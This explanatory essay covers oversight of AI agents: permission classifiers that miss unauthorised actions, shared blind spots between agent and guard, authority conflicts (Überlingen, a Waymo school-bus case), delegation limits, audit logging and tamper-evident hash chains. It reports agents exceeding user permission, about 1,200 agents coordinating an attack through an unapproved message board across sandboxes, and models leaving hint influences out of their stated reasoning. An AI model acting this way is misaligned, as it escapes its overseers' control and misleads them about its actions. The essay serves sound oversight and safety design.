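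Ji and colleagues say that their figure does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests measure different things. Anthropic collected cases in which an agent had overreached in ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues designed theirs around the limits of the user's permission. Anthropic had warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was unclear. Ji and colleagues' figure may also not apply to the current version, because Anthropic has changed the classifier's model and given it more information since their April 2026 test.

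A retest in November suggests that the kind of case matters more than the version. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave the same 128 tasks to newer versions of Claude Code and two competitors, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier allowed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions, or 54%. This can be compared with the earlier 70%, since both figures leave out actions the classifier never reviewed. The lower figure may not reflect any improvement, because the classifier allowed 10 and then 16 of the same 24 actions when the test was repeated twice. Codex allowed 93% and Qwen Code 80%.

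Yang and colleagues also found out why. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, one user asked for old files to be deleted from a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request did not say so, and the guard could not have known the rule.

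This only partly excuses the guard. By Anthropic's own standard, anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so the classifier should have blocked many of these actions. But it already blocked 37% of the permitted ones. Permitted and forbidden actions look alike when requests are this vague, and Yang and colleagues found that the three guards did not block one kind significantly more often than the other. A stricter guard would therefore mostly have stopped more legitimate work.

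When each request included an added sentence stating which items the agent could touch, Claude Code's misses fell to 8% and its wrongly blocked actions to 2%. The agents improved even more, proposing no unauthorised actions in 384 new runs with the added sentence.

Asking the user a question at the start could therefore do more than checking every action, and it takes up the user's time only once. Auto mode instead encourages the agent to keep working without asking for clarification. But users may not supply good rules when asked. The added sentences came from the benchmark's own answers and were complete, while most people who wrote rules in Yan's experiment chose "ask", which put off the decision.

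### Shared blind spots

A second check adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of those actions will get past both. If the second check misses half of what the first one misses, 5% will.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different AI models often chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. It was also greater between more accurate models, so replacing both agent and guard with better versions may reduce the number of mistakes but increase the share that both make.

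This matters for guards because developers often use similar models for the agent and its guard. In the spring test of auto mode, the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic wrote at the time that the classifier ran on the same model. In the November test, Qwen Code used one model for both roles. Neither test shows how many misses came from this similarity, because neither compared a similar guard with a dissimilar one under otherwise equal conditions.

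Buying the guard from another company may help less than expected. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that they made many of the same errors, even across vendors. Its data could not separate shared training from other causes, such as unclear grading rules. Yang and colleagues tested nine models as guards on the same actions, and each missed at least 29% with the original requests. The main problem in their test was missing information, which a different model does not supply.

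Shared errors are also hard to notice. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when two models agree, nothing signals a problem, even if both are wrong. Its test pairs each claim with its opposite, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Developers could test a guard the same way, by asking it on separate occasions whether the user permitted an action and whether the user forbade it.

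A fixed rule does not share a model's blind spots because it does not interpret anything. At Nuro, according to Anthropic, engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete a folder and its contents, and leave the rest to auto mode. Gusto, a payroll software company, gives its agents narrow permissions before the classifier checks any action. If a bad argument leads the classifier at either company to approve deleting a database, the agent may still be unable to do it.

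## Who decides when people and machines disagree?

Claude Code's harness blocks a command that one of the user's deny rules forbids, even if the classifier would allow it. The developers fixed the order of the checks beforehand, so nobody has to settle the disagreement at that moment. Every loop with several components needs a rule, shared by all of them in advance, about whose instruction prevails. Without one, the result can be a disaster even if each component acts sensibly by itself.

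The simplest rule is that the person always prevails, as when a driver turns the wheel and overrides the car's automatic steering. Designers can also let the machine prevail in a few set cases. For example, a trader can't overrule a broker's automatic credit check. Another rule is that the less risky instruction prevails, so either the person or the machine can stop an action, but both must approve it before it goes ahead. Or authority can pass from one to the other at a defined handover, so that only one is in charge at any moment.

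### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a system that detects other aircraft by their radio transponders. If two aircraft come too close, their TCAS units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". The pilots then fly the manoeuvre by hand.

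The sequence below comes from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official report by Germany's air accident investigators.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
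| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller misses the message |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's crew had just begun to descend when TCAS advised a climb. The copilot pointed this out, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The discussion ended when the controller repeated his order to descend. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, because the system sent nothing to the ground and the Boeing's report overlapped with a call from a third aircraft.

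Either the controller or TCAS alone could have prevented the collision. The controller's order came too late to keep the required distance, but the BFU found that it would still have averted the crash if TCAS had not issued its own instructions, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed and the Boeing would have descended. They collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended.

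The written rules did not settle whether pilots should obey the controller or TCAS. The Tupolev's manual called air traffic control the main condition for avoiding collisions and listed the response to a TCAS "climb" as a recommendation, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS's advice. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, left the choice to the pilots' "best judgement and full authority" in its main operating procedures. In 1997 it had advised pilots with conflicting instructions to follow TCAS, but only in training material attached to a letter. ICAO (2002) reminded governments of this advice after the crash.

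The same conflict had already caused a near miss. According to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), two large airliners almost collided over Japan on 31 January 2001, after a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS and pilots manoeuvred against the system's advice. Passengers and crew suffered injuries. The investigation report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

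ICAO (2003) then made explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller orders something else, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may depart from its advice if following it would endanger the aircraft. Under the same procedure, warnings of a stall, dangerous wind or nearby ground take priority over TCAS.

TCAS ranks above the controller partly because the controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate, according to a safety notice to pilots reported by FlightGlobal. Pilots can't reliably judge for themselves either, especially at night. The Tupolev's navigator thought the other aircraft would pass beneath them. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, but a pilot who disregards its advice also endangers the other crew, whose manoeuvre is safe only if both follow the advice. TCAS can reverse its advice when one crew does the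 opposite, but only under certain conditions, including a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. Those conditions never arose at Überlingen.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions on that road to stop. An empty Waymo robotaxi passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board.

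The robotaxi, coming toward the school bus from the other direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The robotaxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The robotaxi drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The car behind the robotaxi followed, and nobody was hurt.

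Senator Edward J. Markey's office contrasts this case with the assurances of all seven companies it questioned, which said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", and Waymo wrote that its software can reject an assistant's suggestions.

Those assurances may hold when the software has firm evidence of its own. A car could reject an assistant's instruction to drive on if its sensors had detected a pedestrian ahead. In Austin, however, the software queried the assistant about the fact it would have needed to reject the answer, so the assistant made the decision in practice, although the software formally had final authority.

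Markey's office also asks whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the picture. Neither seems likely to explain the wrong answer. The assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its staff abroad. The bus still had its stop arms out when the car drove past, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly account for the mistake.

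The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) claims more than the investigators have concluded. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026) still listed the case as ongoing in April, and the preliminary account does not explain why the software sent the question or why the assistant answered as they did.

### Which rule would have helped?

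| Rule | At Überlingen | In Austin |
|---|---|---|
| The person prevails | The controller's order works, but only if the Boeing's crew also ignores TCAS | The car passes the bus |
| The machine prevails in set cases | The Tupolev climbs, the Boeing descends and they miss each other | The car waits only if its software recognises the signals |
| The more cautious instruction prevails | No help, because neither climbing nor descending is clearly more cautious | The car waits |
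| Authority passes at a defined handover | The controller's orders lose their force once TCAS advises a manoeuvre, if the crew knows this | No help, because the person who receives the question answers it wrongly |

The rule "the person prevails" was incomplete at Überlingen because it does not specify which person. The controller wanted the Tupolev to descend, the copilot questioned the descent, and the instructor overruled the copilot. ICAO's old wording gave authority to the pilot in command, who followed the controller's instruction.

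The rule of caution works only when everyone can recognise one option as safer. Staying level may look cautious, but if both crews had done so, they would probably have collided, because their heights differed by only about 50 feet. If only the Tupolev had stayed level, it would probably have been saved, since the Boeing was already descending.

In Austin, waiting was clearly safer and would have caused little delay, since a school bus normally moves on once the pupils have boarded. Waymo could therefore keep the car stopped if the assistant answered "yes", and release it after a "no" only if the software also detected no flashing lights or stop arms. If the assistant and the software disagreed for several minutes, perhaps because a bus had broken down with its lights on, a second assistant could decide. Without a way to end the wait, a cautious rule can leave cars standing in the road, as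 happened during San Francisco's power cut.

Letting the software overrule the assistant might not have helped, because the software has a poor record with school buses. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the US road safety regulator is examining whether a software update fixed a defect that could make Waymo's cars pass a stopped school bus after slowing or stopping. Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars. Reuters does not specify whether the regulator counts passes that followed an assistant's advice, so the incidents may not include the Austin case. People are not reliable either. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's school district recorded thousands of violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers.

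### Handing control to a person

At a handover, whoever receives authority must be able to use it. In aviation, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets different conditions for giving up authority and for taking it back. When an aircraft leaves its assigned path to follow TCAS, its onboard collision-avoidance system, the controller immediately stops being responsible for keeping it clear of other aircraft. Nobody has to agree first, because there is no time. The controller becomes responsible again only after the crew reports that it is returning to normal instructions and the controller acknowledges this.

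The controller may not know for a time that responsibility has moved. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report their descent, and the BFU recommended developing a way for TCAS to send its advice to the ground automatically.

Drivers face a harder version of the problem, because they may be reading or watching a film when an automated car signals them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such handovers and measures takeover time from the signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis of 520 cases, the mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

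A single experiment can understate how much drivers vary in the time they need to take over from an automated system. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 people in a driving simulator took 3.12 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.62 seconds, so a five-second limit would probably have suited nearly all of them. But across studies, a substantial minority of drivers take much longer than average, especially when they are absorbed in another task, so a limit set at the average would be too short for many drivers.

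A driver taking over from an automated car can start steering before they understand the traffic. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the cars. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' relative speeds. In another study, drivers in a simulator took about 12 seconds to feel safe enough to take over. These times also matter for remote assistants, who join a scene partway through and see it only on a screen.

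| What the person has to do | Time found in experiments |
|---|---|
| Begin to steer or brake | 2.72 seconds on average |
| Notice a developing hazard | About 8 seconds |
| Feel safe enough to take over | About 12 seconds |
| Reproduce the positions of nearby cars | 7 to 20 seconds |
| Judge their relative speeds | 20 seconds or more |

Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems in cars, the driver can override the system at any time. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand", keeps driving, and switches off whatever the driver was watching on the car's own displays. If the driver does not respond, the car begins to bring itself to a stop, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand.

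Ten seconds is almost four times the average takeover time, but it is less than many people need to understand the traffic around them. The car must therefore keep driving safely during that time and be able to stop without help. A driver who takes the wheel after two seconds may override a system that has more accurate information about the situation.

Longer warnings only partly solve this. Liang and colleagues found that takeovers improve when drivers get more time than they need, but worsen when the warning comes far too early, partly because drivers may treat it as a false alarm. They propose that cars predict how long each driver needs to take over and add a margin, but this still needs testing. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites researchers who recommend that the car stop without asking the driver to take over when the driver could hardly regain stable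 control.

Some handovers come too late for the person to take control. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. The driver was formally in charge when the car left its lane, but nobody was actually in control. A company that records such a request as a completed handover shifts the blame to a person who had no chance to act.

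Software agents can usually wait longer for a person, provided they stop in a safe state. An engineer who takes over a half-finished database migration needs to know which steps the agent has completed, which are still running and what it was about to do. Once the engineer confirms the takeover, the agent should stop changing the database. Otherwise, both may try to repair the same fault in different ways.

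### Passing authority down a chain of agents

An agent with a large task may divide it among other agents, which may divide their parts again. Suppose a company lets an agent spend $5,000 on organising a conference, and the agent delegates the venue, catering and travel to three others. If it gives each of them the same $5,000 limit, together they can spend $15,000 without any of them exceeding it. To prevent this, the agent has to split the $5,000 among them, or the harness has to deduct every purchase from one shared budget.

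An agent should never have more permissions than the agent that delegated the task to it. If the company has forbidden the main agent to send the guest list outside the company, the same rule must apply to the catering agent. The main agent may omit the rule when it describes the task, so it is safer for the harness to deny the catering agent access to the list, or to check every message that leaves the company.

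An approval also must not come to cover more as it passes between agents. If a manager approves one hotel booking, the approval still covers only that booking when it reaches the venue agent. The harness should check the manager's recorded approval, not rely on a message from the main agent that the manager agreed. Otherwise one mistaken or deceived agent could authorise anything the agents below it do.

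Agents can also contradict each other. If the venue agent books a room for 60 people and the catering agent orders food for 80, the main agent can decide, as long as it stays within its own limits. A decision that would change those limits should go to one named person who is accountable for the whole task.

The night of the Überlingen collision shows why such duties must be assigned to someone. Technicians were working on Zurich's systems and had switched off the main telephone system. BFU found that nobody had the specific job of telling neighbouring control centres. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert about the two aircraft about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through. Zurich had also assigned a manager to support its controller during the work, but nobody had told the controller, who took him for another technician.

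Naming an accountable person does not by itself give that person control. Someone responsible for hundreds of agents can at most be over the loop. If they don't understand what the agents can do or can't change the agents' permissions, the company has only chosen whom to blame if something goes wrong.

The accountable person also needs a record of the messages between agents. If the catering agent ordered too much food because the venue agent gave it the wrong number, the two agents' actions alone won't show where the mistake began. The harness can keep this record by carrying every message, but the record is complete only if the agents have no other way to communicate.

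*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to keep programs apart. But according to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 of them used a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved.

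An empty message record is weak evidence that agents worked independently, because an agent may have copied another's conclusion without the record showing it. Limits on each agent are not enough when agents can work together. A limit of 20 emails an hour for each of 1,200 agents still allows 24,000 emails an hour, so the group also needs a limit. Before relying on isolation, engineers should try to pass a message from one sandbox to another by every route they can think of, including shared files and outside websites.

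## What must a log record to explain a decision?

A log can list everything a system did without explaining why. In the Austin school bus case, investigators know that the remote assistant answered "No" but have not explained why. To find out, they would need at least the picture the assistant was looking at.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock accident investigation involving a robot worn on the upper body. Volunteers played the wearer, the witnesses and the investigators. The investigators compared the testimony with the robot's log to work out what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again. For software agents, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists eight things to establish: why the agent acted; which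 source, model, memory, permission and tool it used; who approved the action; and what changed.

### From questions to fields

| What an investigator asks | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| What did the system perceive? | The inputs, or references to the exact versions it received |
| Which options and rules applied? | The proposed action, any alternatives the system compared, the version of each rule and the guard's result |
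| What did the system do? | The exact command, the time, and the identity and version of the component that ran it |
| Who approved the action? | The person's name, answer and reason, and what was on their screen |
| What followed? | The outcome, and a link from each event to the one that led to it (its parent) |

A log needs to record the versions of a system's components because they change between an accident and its investigation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open-source standard for recording what software does, has separate fields for the model a program requested, such as "gpt-4", and the model that responded, such as "gpt-4-0613". An investigator needs the second name because a provider can change which model it runs for requests to "gpt-4".

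The log should also show where an instruction came from. In an example by Darapaneni and colleagues, a government office uses a chain of agents to handle complaints. One agent requests a refund tool for the next agent, along with the right to pay up to 5,000 rupees. The software denies both requests because the requesting agent doesn't have those rights itself. The log entry lists the instruction's source as "retrieved content", meaning it came from a document rather than the official in charge. An investigator can use that field to decide where to look for an attack without reading every agent's messages.

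### A deleted table

In an invented example, an engineer asks an agent to tidy a company's database. The agent deletes a table of prices called "rates_old", which the billing program still uses.

| Entry | Time | Component | Event | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | Dana, engineer | Asks the agent to delete tables that nobody has read for 90 days | None |
| 2 | 14:02:31 | Agent 3.2 | Opens usage report 118 | 1 |
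| 3 | 14:02:50 | Agent 3.2 | Proposes deleting "rates_old" and writes "not read for 131 days" | 2 |
| 4 | 14:02:50 | Guard, rules version 12 | Holds the command, because deleting a table needs approval | 3 |
| 5 | 14:09:22 | Omar, reviewer | Sees the command and the agent's sentence, and approves with the reason "old and unused" | 4 |
| 6 | 14:09:23 | Harness | Runs the command, and the database confirms the deletion | 5 |
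| 7 | 18:00:04 | Billing program 7.1 | Stops its monthly run because "rates_old" is missing | Billing schedule |

A reader starts with the failure in entry 7. Its parent is the billing schedule, because the billing program has no information about the agent. The reader therefore searches for the table's name, finds the deletion in entry 6 and follows the parent links back to the usage report.

The company kept a copy of report 118. It does give 131 days for "rates_old", but its heading shows that it counts only reads on the main server, and the billing program reads from a second server. The agent read the report correctly, the guard held the command as designed, and Omar had no sign that anything was wrong. The company should make the report cover both servers.

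Now suppose that entry 2 said only "opens usage report", and that a new report replaces the old one every night. The next morning's report no longer lists the table, so the figure of 131 days appears only in the agent's own sentence. The reader cannot tell from the other fields whether the old report was incomplete or the agent misread it, and therefore doesn't know whether to improve the report or to improve the agent or check its figures.

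Darapaneni and colleagues propose a similar test for wrong answers from systems that look up documents. They attribute the error to the search if the retrieved text lacked the necessary facts, and to the model if the text contained those facts but the answer contradicted them. In a simulation with 600 wrong answers, this rule identified the planted cause 91% of the time. Real cases would probably be harder because another model has to judge what the text contained, and it makes mistakes.

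The log must also record events outside the agent. *Can AI Autonomously Build, Operate, and Use the Entire Data Stack?* (Agarwal, Amini and colleagues, 2025) points out that a problem's root cause may lie in a different layer from the one where the problem appears. A log of the agent alone would have ended at entry 6, which records a successful deletion.

### What existing recorders leave out

Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. Modern ones record more than 1,000 parameters (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, 2022) and typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data (*Robot Accident Investigation*, 2020). These parameters show what an aircraft did, but rarely why the crew flew it that way. At Überlingen, they could show the Tupolev descending, but the separate cockpit voice recorder preserved the copilot's remark that TCAS had advised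 a climb.

A car's crash recorder stores data such as speed and braking, in some cases for as little as 30 seconds. UN Regulation 160, which covers these recorders, excludes the date, time and location of the crash and any information about the driver, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

UN Regulation 157 requires cars with automated lane keeping to have a recorder in addition to the crash recorder, mainly to show when the system was in control. The events it must record include switching the system on or off, demanding that the driver take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre and detecting a collision. Each entry has the date, the time and, where appropriate, a reason, and investigators must be able to identify the software version. The recorder also notes when the crash recorder triggers, so investigators can match the two records and supply the date and time missing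 from the crash record.

The log gives times only to the nearest second. If it shows a takeover demand and the driver's steering one second apart, the real gap could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two seconds. That is a large uncertainty when drivers take 2.72 seconds on average to respond. The required entries also leave out what the sensors detected, so they can show that the car demanded a takeover because of an "unplanned event", but not that the event was a ladder in the road.

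Newer rules partly fill this gap. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which require a data recorder in every such vehicle, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an April proposal that would require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. The drafters amended the recording rules again before adoption, so the final requirement may differ. If only collisions and similar events trigger the cameras, the recorder would keep no images of a case like Austin, where the car broke the law without hitting anything.

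Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots in 2017. It would record the robot's sensor readings, movements and decisions, ideally with reasons. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* turns this into a draft standard. In its example, a wheeled robot logs the decision code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected", next to the sensor readings that led it to turn left. But both the decision field and the reason within it are optional, so a robot could meet the draft standard without logging any decisions. The draft has a field for a person's commands but none for approvals.

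Logs need sequence numbers as well as timestamps, especially when several components have their own clocks. In the draft's sample log, a "Run" command has the same timestamp as a "Halt" command issued about eleven seconds earlier, evidently by mistake. A reader can still place it correctly because the records are numbered in order.

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, grades a system's transparency from 0 to 5, with separate grades for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A robot that explains itself well to its user can therefore still get a low grade for investigators if it keeps no usable log. The standard does not define a recorder or a common data format, so two systems with the same grade may keep quite different records.

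OpenTelemetry comes closest to a common format for agents. It divides a task into timed operations called spans, each linked to its parent, with fields for the agent's version, the model and its settings. Its rules for agents still have "Development" status, so they can change. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* argues that the format suits developers looking for bugs better than it suits auditors. The format can record a tool call and its result, but has no standard field for whether a policy permitted the call or a person approved it. In the deleted-table example, entries 2, 3 and 6 would fit the format well, but the company would need to add its own fields for entries 4 and 5.

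### A fuller record for an agent

The cybersecurity design by Fatouros and colleagues includes most of what OpenTelemetry lacks. Its log records every prompt, document search, tool call, model call, human decision, report and refused request. Each event refers to a "security context", which identifies the user and their role, the tools and data the agent may use, and whether the work began with a chat, an alert or a schedule. For each refused request, the log also records which rule the request broke.

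Components can only add to this log. To correct an entry, they add a new one that refers to the original, so a reader can see both the mistake and the correction. (This rule does not by itself stop someone with access to the storage from changing old entries.)

For the suspicious request to transfer €184,000, the record cites the email, a security alert and a profile of the client's usual language. It also lists the searches the agent ran and the agent's reason for choosing the middle tier of approval. But that tier requires no written justification, so the log could contain the analyst's signature and no reason for it.

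The design stores references to sensitive evidence instead of copies where it can. This keeps private emails out of the log, but if the mail server later deletes a message, the reference no longer works. Fatouros and colleagues plan to check that at least 95% of findings have their evidence fields filled in. That would catch empty fields but not irrelevant references.

### Why a record of actions is not yet an explanation

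The log of the deleted table shows that the agent opened the report and then proposed the deletion, but it does not prove that the report led to the proposal. The agent might have chosen the table because its name ended in "old", regardless of what the report contained.

To distinguish these explanations, engineers can replay the decision. They give the same model the same instructions and inputs, except for a corrected report. Because a model's output varies, they need to run both versions many times. If the agent proposes the deletion in 19 of 20 runs with the original report and in 1 of 20 with the corrected one, the error in the report led to the proposal. If it proposes the deletion equally often in both, they should change the table's name next.

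To replay a decision, engineers need the full input, the model's version and its settings. One setting is the seed, a number that controls the random choices in a model's output. OpenTelemetry has a field for it but notes that reusing a seed only makes the same result more likely. If the provider no longer offers the old model, engineers can test only its replacement, which may decide differently.

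### Can a model's written reasoning explain what it did?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a harness can log this text as a possible explanation of the decision if the provider makes it available. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the answer, and they usually test this by planting a hint in the prompt.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) shows how such a test works. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer. They then ask again, adding a hint that a Stanford professor favours a different, randomly chosen option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it. The usual test then counts the model's reasoning as faithful if it mentions the hint.

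Studies differ widely on how often models acknowledge hints in their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a 2025 Anthropic study of models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 found rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) found an overall rate of 69.7% when a Claude Sonnet model judged the reasoning, but 82.6% with a method that combined keyword patterns and another model. The gap between the two methods was largest, at 43 points, for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. Any such rate therefore depends partly on what the judge accepts as an acknowledgement.

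*Lie to Me* also used keyword searches to compare the reasoning with the final answer that a user sees. The last row of the table gives the overall rates reported in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*.

| Models | Reasoning mentions the hint | Final answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| All models in the study | 87.5% | 28.6% |

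The gap is far too large to explain away, even though the three named models are the most extreme cases and a keyword search can count a passing mention as an acknowledgement. A log that keeps only an agent's final message would lose most of what the reasoning contains about such influences.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint and that a model can mention a hint that had no effect. For example, a professor's opinion might prompt a model to look for arguments for that option, and the model might then choose it because of those arguments. Reasoning that gave only the arguments would be incomplete but not false. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as deception, although the study used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. An investigator would still need to know that the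 professor's opinion influenced the answer.

A model's written reasoning can also come after its decision. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a study that examined models' internal activity and found that some models settle on an answer early but keep writing reasoning as if they were still deciding.

An investigator can therefore use written reasoning as a lead, like a witness's statement. If the agent wrote that it chose "rates_old" because of its name, that would be a good reason to test the name first. The name may still have mattered if the agent did not mention it. At the rate of 69.7%, the reasoning would omit about 30 of every 100 influences like those tested. It is unclear how well this figure applies to agents on long tasks, because the experiments used planted hints. The log should label the reasoning as the model's own account and keep it separate from events that other software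 recorded.

### The cost of recording everything

Text takes up little space unless a system stores it repeatedly. An agent's model typically receives the whole conversation again at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 2 kilobytes, saving the full input every time takes about 10 megabytes, while saving each message once takes 200 kilobytes. At 1,000 steps, the totals are about 1 gigabyte and 2 megabytes. Images are much larger. A robot that follows the ethical black box's example and saves a 307-kilobyte picture every ten seconds collects about 2.7 gigabytes a day, so the recorder overwrites its oldest records when it is full.

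Developers often save space by keeping records of only a sample of tasks. This works for measuring average speed, but if a company keeps one task in ten at random, there is a 90% chance that it will have no record of a particular accident. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore recommend complete records for anything that someone may later rely on, and samples only for performance data.

A complete log is also a new store of personal data. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain sensitive information and makes recording them optional. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest keeping the structure of every event, but keeping the content only when the system stored, sent or acted on its output, or when a guard refused that output or sent it for review. For other events, the log would replace the content with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from it. A hash of report 118 could confirm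 that a copy found later was genuine, but nobody could rebuild the report from it. The company would have to keep the report itself for as long as it might need to explain the deletion.

People also have to be able to read the log. The 200 kilobytes from a 100-step task come to about 33,000 words, which take more than two hours to read. The OpenTelemetry project had a similar problem when it recorded each message as a separate event. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, long conversations produced too many events and the events were hard to search, so the project replaced them with one record for each model call.

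Short entries like those for the deleted table, each linked to its full content, let a reader find the relevant step before opening any documents. Fatouros and colleagues propose testing a log's usability by whether someone can find the cause of a failed task in under five minutes on average. A company could run this test by planting faults and asking an engineer who did not build the system to find them.

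## How can anyone tell that a log has been altered?

Anyone who can write to a log's storage can usually change existing entries too. In the example of the deleted table, Omar approved the deletion with the reason "old and unused". After the billing program fails that evening, his manager could open the database that holds the log and change the reason to "checked with billing". An ordinary database would then show the new text as if it had always been there. Cryptography can't prevent this, but it can let others detect the change if someone outside the manager's control kept a small piece of evidence from before the change.

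### Chaining entries together

That evidence is usually a hash, the kind of short fingerprint that someone could use to check a copy of report 118. The common hash function SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash from data of any length. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

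In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. This example uses invented hashes, shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The guard holds the deletion of "rates_old" | 2d80 | 7c1e |
| 5 | Omar approves: "old and unused" | 7c1e | a94b |
| 6 | The harness runs the deletion | a94b | 30f6 |

If the manager changes Omar's reason, the hash of entry 5 becomes, say, 58d2. Entry 6 still contains the old hash, a94b, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. But the manager can also put 58d2 into entry 6 and recompute that entry's hash, which becomes e07c. The chain is consistent again, and only someone who wrote down the old final hash, 30f6, can tell that anything changed.

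A hash chain is weakest at its end, even against a careless forger. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) altered a log of 10,000 agent events at ten positions. A hash chain exposed nine of the edits but missed the one to the last entry, because no later entry contained that entry's hash.

Chains are also slow to check. *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* points out that a reader has to recompute every hash from an early entry to the end of the chain to confirm that the entry belongs to it.

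### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree avoids most of this work by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose the log of the deleted table has eight entries, and H5 is the hash of entry 5. The software hashes each neighboring pair together, so H5 and H6 produce H5–6. It then combines the results in the same way until one hash is left, called the root.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Top | Root |
| Third | H1–4, H5–8 |
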